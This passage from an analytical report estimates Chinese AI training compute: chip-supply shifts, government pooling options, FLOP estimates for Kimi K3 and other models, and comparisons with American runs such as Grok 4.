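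Meanwhile, the companies' hardware is becoming less alike. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that the three are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. According to Mint, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services and may redirect up to half of that.

| Company | Where more of its 2027 budget may go |
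|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame, which it backs; Huawei remains its largest Chinese supplier |
| Alibaba | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | its own chips, along with Huawei and Cambricon |

If the companies carry out these plans, combining two fleets would increasingly mean combining two or three makes of chip. The discounts for ownership and chip mix would then overlap more than they already do.

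### What Beijing could order

China's government could override some of these divisions. It has already told companies to leave most of their H200s in Hong Kong, so it can influence what they do with chips they have paid for. It controls the three telecom operators, and local governments funded many of the computing centres. An order to cancel a cluster's bookings, suspend its services and hand it to one developer could take effect within days.

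The Colossus deal gives a rough price. Even if the full $15 billion a year were for Colossus 1, the rent would be $50,000 a year per H100e. At that rate, Bayin's 123,000 H100e would rent for about $1.5 billion for 90 days. Chinese rents may differ, and this figure leaves out the loss of users and customers. Still, a government that wanted one very large run could afford it.

Moving the chips would be much slower. A campus can take more chips only if it has the power, cooling and space for them. Horinger's three operating buildings have empty racks for about 26,000 H100e, or about 34,000 Ascend 910Cs. Crews would have to dismantle the machines at other sites, transport them and reconnect them. That would probably take about as long as installing new chips, which can take several months, and a 90-day run could start only afterwards.

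A government order also cannot make a Cambricon chip run Huawei's software. Cunningham notes that several Chinese platforms can send separate jobs to different makes of chip. The government could pay engineers to write code that lets a single large run use mixed chips, but they would still need time to test it.

New chips are easier to concentrate than installed ones because nothing has to be dismantled. Huawei could send most of a year's output to one campus instead of dividing it among dozens of customers. The Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would total about 160,000 H100e, more than Bayin, but they would arrive so late in the year that concentrating them would matter only for runs in 2027.

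### The national platform for spare compute

The government's main plan for pooling computing capacity leaves the chips where they are. *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Reuters, describes a cloud platform that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was exploring in 2025 with the three telecom operators. The platform would combine unused capacity from data centres around the country and sell it as one service.

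The plan was a response to overbuilding. Local governments and startups had built hundreds of data centres, often assuming that state bodies would rent them. Many ran at 20 to 30% of capacity. Over the 18 months before the report, companies and officials scrapped more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

Suppose a local centre is the size of Shenzhen's cluster, with 7,600 H100e, and runs at 25% of capacity. It would have 5,700 H100e to spare, and 22 such centres together would have as much as Bayin. A customer with hundreds of small jobs could use nearly all of the centres' spare capacity, but a training run could use only what is spare at one centre or a few.

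Tom's Hardware names two obstacles. First, many data centres in western China miss the government's 20-millisecond latency target, which matters for services that must respond immediately but not for a training job inside one building. Second, some centres use Nvidia chips and others use Huawei's, which need different software. Customers may therefore have to choose one make of chip, which could leave many Huawei centres half empty.

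China has tried this before. *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes the China Computing Net, which the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory leads with Huawei. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, predicted that people would buy computing power as they buy electricity, without caring where it comes from. MERICS doubted that companies would set competition aside to share their resources and warned that rival agencies could waste money on overlapping projects.

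Gao's comparison applies to separate jobs, such as evaluation and data generation, but not to a synchronous training run. A developer could send those separate jobs to the platform to free its main campus for training.

### A pooled American project

In Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagined a US government project that fully pooled private AI compute and spent as large a share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak. They concluded that it could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

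They estimated that scale in two ways. Spending 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion, a year for three years would buy enough chips for 1.2e29 FLOP in a 100-day run. Extending the trend in Nvidia's American sales gave a stock of about 27 million H100e, which would supply about 1.8e29 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision. The usual measure gives only a third as much, 6.2e28 FLOP.

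Berg and Ho then checked whether one place could supply the electricity. They estimated the demand at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, and found that planned gas-fired power stations could meet it with government help. They assumed ample money and political support and didn't examine other physical bottlenecks, such as the network or the failure rate of a cluster that size. They also acknowledged that such a large increase in scale would require test runs, which take time.

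Most of the project's gain comes from buying new chips and installing them on a site designed for a single run. Its planners would have two and a half years to do this, and would buy mostly from one maker. A Chinese project training in December 2026 would have to use the chips already installed, at their current campuses.

Berg and Ho separately estimate that pooling, without faster construction, would multiply the compute of the largest American project by four to five. They assume the largest run would remain the same fraction of the project's total compute. That is reasonable for a company whose chips are already in large clusters, but not for a country that would be adding hundreds of small sites. If Beijing gave one developer both Bayin and Horinger, with no other work running on them, the largest run would be only 1.7 times as large as on Bayin alone. Giving the developer every other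 data centre in China would add much less, unless one of them holds a larger cluster than the public record shows.

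## Kimi K3, ByteDance and the largest known Chinese runs

Known Chinese training runs have used much less compute than one large campus could supply. Kimi K3, a language model that Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, probably took about 2.2e25 FLOP. Under the usual assumptions, Bayin alone could supply almost 13 times as much in 90 days. Published estimates for only a few other Chinese models come close to K3's, though ByteDance may have done a larger training run.

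### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts that sends each token through 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, also lists two shared experts, which process every token.

The missing number is the amount of training data, which Moonshot has not disclosed, according to Cunningham. He assumed 35 trillion tokens, as for LongCat-2.0, and estimated about 2.4e25 FLOP. The simple rule gives slightly less:

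6 × 104e9 active parameters × 35e12 tokens = 2.2e25 FLOP

He doesn't explain the extra 10%, but it matters little next to the uncertainty about the data.

| Training tokens | FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 1.2e25 | 5,400 |
| 35 trillion | 2.2e25 | 9,500 |
| 50 trillion | 3.1e25 | 13,500 |
| 60 trillion | 3.7e25 | 16,200 |

Thirty-five trillion tokens seems a sensible guess, given the estimates for other models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7e24 FLOP to train, which works out to 33 trillion tokens for a model with 49 billion active parameters. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, implies 36 trillion. Moonshot used only 15.5 trillion for its previous generation, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). But Epoch AI's compute estimate for the later Kimi K2.5 is about twice what that much data would require,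 so Moonshot may have trained the same model on about as many tokens again.

The simple rule should hold fairly well for K3, even though it omits the work of comparing tokens with each other. In a standard model, that work quadruples when the text doubles in length. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, explains that about three quarters of K3's layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their work only doubles.

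Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2. If this means K2's methods need 2.5 times as much compute as K3's to reach the same quality, they would have needed about 5.5e25 FLOP to match K3. That helps explain how a run of this size produced a model that trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Moonshot's own tests.

K3 also didn't need a bigger cluster than LongCat-2.0 did. At 30% utilisation, 17,000 H100e would complete 2.2e25 FLOP in 50 days. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days (33 to 146, depending on utilisation and failures). The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically finish in about five. A 90-day run would take about 27,000 950DTs, which match about 13,700 H100e in rated speed. Under the usual assumptions, his 2.4e25 FLOP would need 10,400 H100e. His allowance for failures and restarts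 probably explains most of the difference.

These calculations are for a run of K3's size and don't describe how Moonshot actually trained K3. Cunningham thinks Moonshot and DeepSeek still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### ByteDance's ten trillion parameters

On 7 August 2026, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times K3's total. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it and got no immediate response from ByteDance. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*, the company wants the model to rival Anthropic's Mythos.

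A model's total parameter count isn't enough to determine its training compute. LongCat-2.0 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token and K3 uses 3.7%. Solar Open, a much smaller Korean model, uses 12%, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The active share alone could therefore change the compute of a 10-trillion-parameter model by a factor of four, and the amount of data could change it further. Without the number of active parameters or details of the cluster, any FLOP figure would be a guess.

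The reported size sets only a low minimum for memory, so a record number of parameters wouldn't by itself require the largest cluster yet. At 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of such a model is 120 to 160 terabytes. About 940 to 1,250 Ascend 910Cs could hold that, not counting intermediate results. Bayin, which ByteDance probably uses, may have some 162,000 910Cs.

ByteDance might run such a job at Bayin on Huawei chips, or in Johor on Nvidia chips, in a cluster that Oracle runs for it under American jurisdiction.

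Chip supply is more likely than money to limit ByteDance. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance had set aside about 85 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion) for AI processors in 2026. At $25,000 each, that would buy about 470,000 H200s. ByteDance had received only about 10,000 of them by autumn, so what it can train depends mostly on Huawei chips, rented chips and the chips it already owned.

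### The largest runs with an estimate

The table combines Epoch AI's August 2026 data with its older list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which dates from about mid-2025. The K3 and LongCat figures come from the simple rule. A dash means neither source lists the hardware.

| Model | Developer | Released | FLOP | Confidence | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai | by mid-2025 | 3.6e25 | low; inferred from test scores | – |
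| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | by mid-2025 | 2.5e25 | high | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.2e25 | moderate; data assumed | probably Nvidia |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5e25 | speculative | – |
| GLM-4 (0116) | Z.ai | by mid-2025 | 1.2e25 | high | – |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | by mid-2025 | 1.1e25 | high | presumably Ascend |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | June 2026 | 1.0e25 | fairly high; company figures | almost certainly Ascend |
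| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7e24 | likely | probably Nvidia, some Ascend |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | likely | – |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4e24 | likely | – |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | no estimate | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | no estimate | – | – |

K3 is therefore not clearly the largest. GLM-4-Plus has a higher estimate, but Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fitted a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose compute is known, and read off the compute that matched GLM-4-Plus's score. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

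For all three individually named Chinese models in that trial, the estimate was too high.

| Model | Actual FLOP | Estimate from test scores | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |

If the GLM-4-Plus estimate is off by the same factors, the true figure is between 7.8e24 and 3.2e25, so it could be above K3's or well below it.

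Doubao-pro is a stronger rival to K3 for the largest known Chinese run because Epoch AI calculated its 2.5e25 FLOP from its parameter count and amount of training data. K3 took more compute only if Moonshot trained it on more than 40 trillion tokens. Either way, the largest well-supported estimate for a Chinese run seems to have hardly grown in the year before K3's release.

The hardware column is mostly guesswork. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips in some of the training. Cunningham points out that "training" covers several stages and Huawei didn't specify which one. DeepSeek may have pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips and used Ascends only for later refinement.

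*The Dark Pool*, a newsletter article, states that Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 on 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, but this is unconfirmed, and Epoch AI's table gives no compute for the model. That many chips would equal about 34,000 H100e, twice LongCat's cluster, and make up a sixth of all the 910Bs in ChinaTalk's count. Renting that capacity for 90 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per H100e-hour would cost $110 to $220 million. Z.ai spent $216 million on rented research compute in the year to June 2025, so it would have needed a much larger budget or a very favourable deal.

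### The largest run anywhere

In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which the American company xAI released on 9 July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is about 23 times the central estimate for K3, which came out a year later. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on 60 trillion tokens, Grok 4 used 13 times as much compute. Epoch AI rates the Grok 4 estimate as speculative, but its estimate for the earlier Grok 3 is nearly as high, at 4.6e26 FLOP, and is based on better information.

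K3 took about as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Epoch AI estimates took 2.1e25 FLOP. K3 is far more capable, thanks to three years of improvements in methods and data. GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6e25 FLOP, about three times as much as K3, though that estimate is speculative too.

The gap may be wider than these figures imply, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for most of the American models released since Grok 4. It found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of such growth after Grok 4 would give 2.5e27 FLOP, more than a hundred times K3's total, but no published estimate puts any training run at that scale.

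A larger run doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any previous model. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had found. Finding such improvements takes experiments, which use chips that could otherwise go to the final run.

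### Research compute outside the final run

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those totals with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They worked out the cost of each final run as follows:

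cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For peak speed, they normally used the Nvidia H800's 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. They assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training, a lower rate for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They ran a simulation with 50,000 draws to carry these ranges through to the result. Because a company pays for research before it releases a model, they matched each year of spending with models released over a 12-month period shifted one quarter later.

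| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to small experiments, tests of ideas, synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu count post-training of the released models in the final runs, so the share for pre-training alone is lower than the table shows.

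However, these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments involve more debugging, failed jobs and waiting than a final run, so each dollar buys fewer useful operations. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, one of which, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding Hailuo training reduces MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

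At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, Z.ai's $216 million budget would rent 8,200 to 16,400 H800s for a year. Under the usual assumptions, those chips would supply 1.9e25 to 3.8e25 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.6, which Z.ai released in September 2025, took 4.4e24 FLOP to train. Z.ai could therefore have trained a model with roughly four to nine times as much compute if it had rented all those chips in one cluster and stopped its other research for three months.

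Few developers would take that risk. A flaw in the design might appear only after weeks of training, when most of the money has been spent. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that before a large run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

The work after pre-training has also grown. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then taught a single model to imitate them. During training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, temporary virtual machines in which the model could attempt tasks.

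Cunningham estimates that the final run may take one fifth or less of the compute used by a whole programme like K3's. With 2.4e25 FLOP for the final run, the programme would need at least 1.2e26 FLOP, or about 13,000 H100e running for a year. He thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support such a programme.

A company that is catching up might be able to skip some experiments by reading the leaders' papers or training on their models' output, which would leave more compute for the final run. MiniMax fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to tell whether this is generally true.

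### Sparse models

Design choices also reduce the compute needed for the final run. If all of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters were active, training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 5.9e26 FLOP, more than Grok 4 took. That would require about 255,000 H100e for 90 days, more than Bayin, Horinger and Zhangbei have combined. With only 104 billion parameters active, the run needs about 4% of that compute.

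The two models would not be equally good, but a sparse model uses its compute efficiently. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a commentary on Moonshot's previous model, describes a "sparsity scaling law" in which adding experts lowers the model's error at the same compute.

Developers also try to save compute because they will have to serve the model after training it. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 64 attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 has 128. Doubling K2's heads would have reduced the error by only 0.5 to 1.2%, but would have increased the compute needed to answer a user by 83% for a text of 128,000 tokens. After launching K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of compute to serve users.

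### Release deadlines

Developers also limit their runs to keep up with competitors' releases. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, a newsletter article on the Chinese AI industry, reports that nearly every leading Chinese developer except DeepSeek rushed out a flagship model in the weeks before Chinese New Year on 17 February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February and Alibaba a Qwen 3.5 model on 16 February, according to Epoch AI's table. Rumours that DeepSeek would release V4 before the holiday had put pressure on the others, but V4 didn't appear until late April.

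Z.ai followed GLM-5 with GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June, at intervals of 55 and 70 days. If each model had come from a new 90-day run, the runs would have overlapped and had to share the company's chips. Z.ai more likely refined one base model several times. That takes less compute, so frequent releases are not evidence of frequent large runs.

Solar Open's developers say they sized the model to meet a deadline. They had 480 Nvidia B200s and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months, so they chose about 100 billion parameters, with 10 billion active. The finished model has 12 billion active parameters, and training it took 1.4e24 FLOP by the simple rule. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the cluster could have supplied about 2.8e24 FLOP in 90 days under the usual assumptions, so even a team that planned around its hardware used only about half of the nominal amount. Lower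 utilisation or a shorter run could explain the difference.

### Runs that nobody disclosed

Some Chinese runs may be larger than the table shows because their developers published too little. A developer that used smuggled chips, for example, would have a reason not to describe its cluster. In its mid-2025 search, Epoch AI identified 33 models worldwide that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. ChinaTalk's 50% increase for understated compute is a judgement rather than a measurement.

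Publishing a model's weights limits how much training compute its developer could hide. Anyone can download K3 and count its active parameters, so only the amount of training data is uncertain. To match Grok 4's training compute, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 800 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as Meituan reported for LongCat-2.0.

No such check is possible for models that a company offers only through its own service, such as Qwen3.7-Max, or never releases. A model's performance gives a weak clue to its training compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, barely above the 152.7 of GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.7-Max with ten times the compute of its Chinese rivals, the extra compute improved its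 performance very little.
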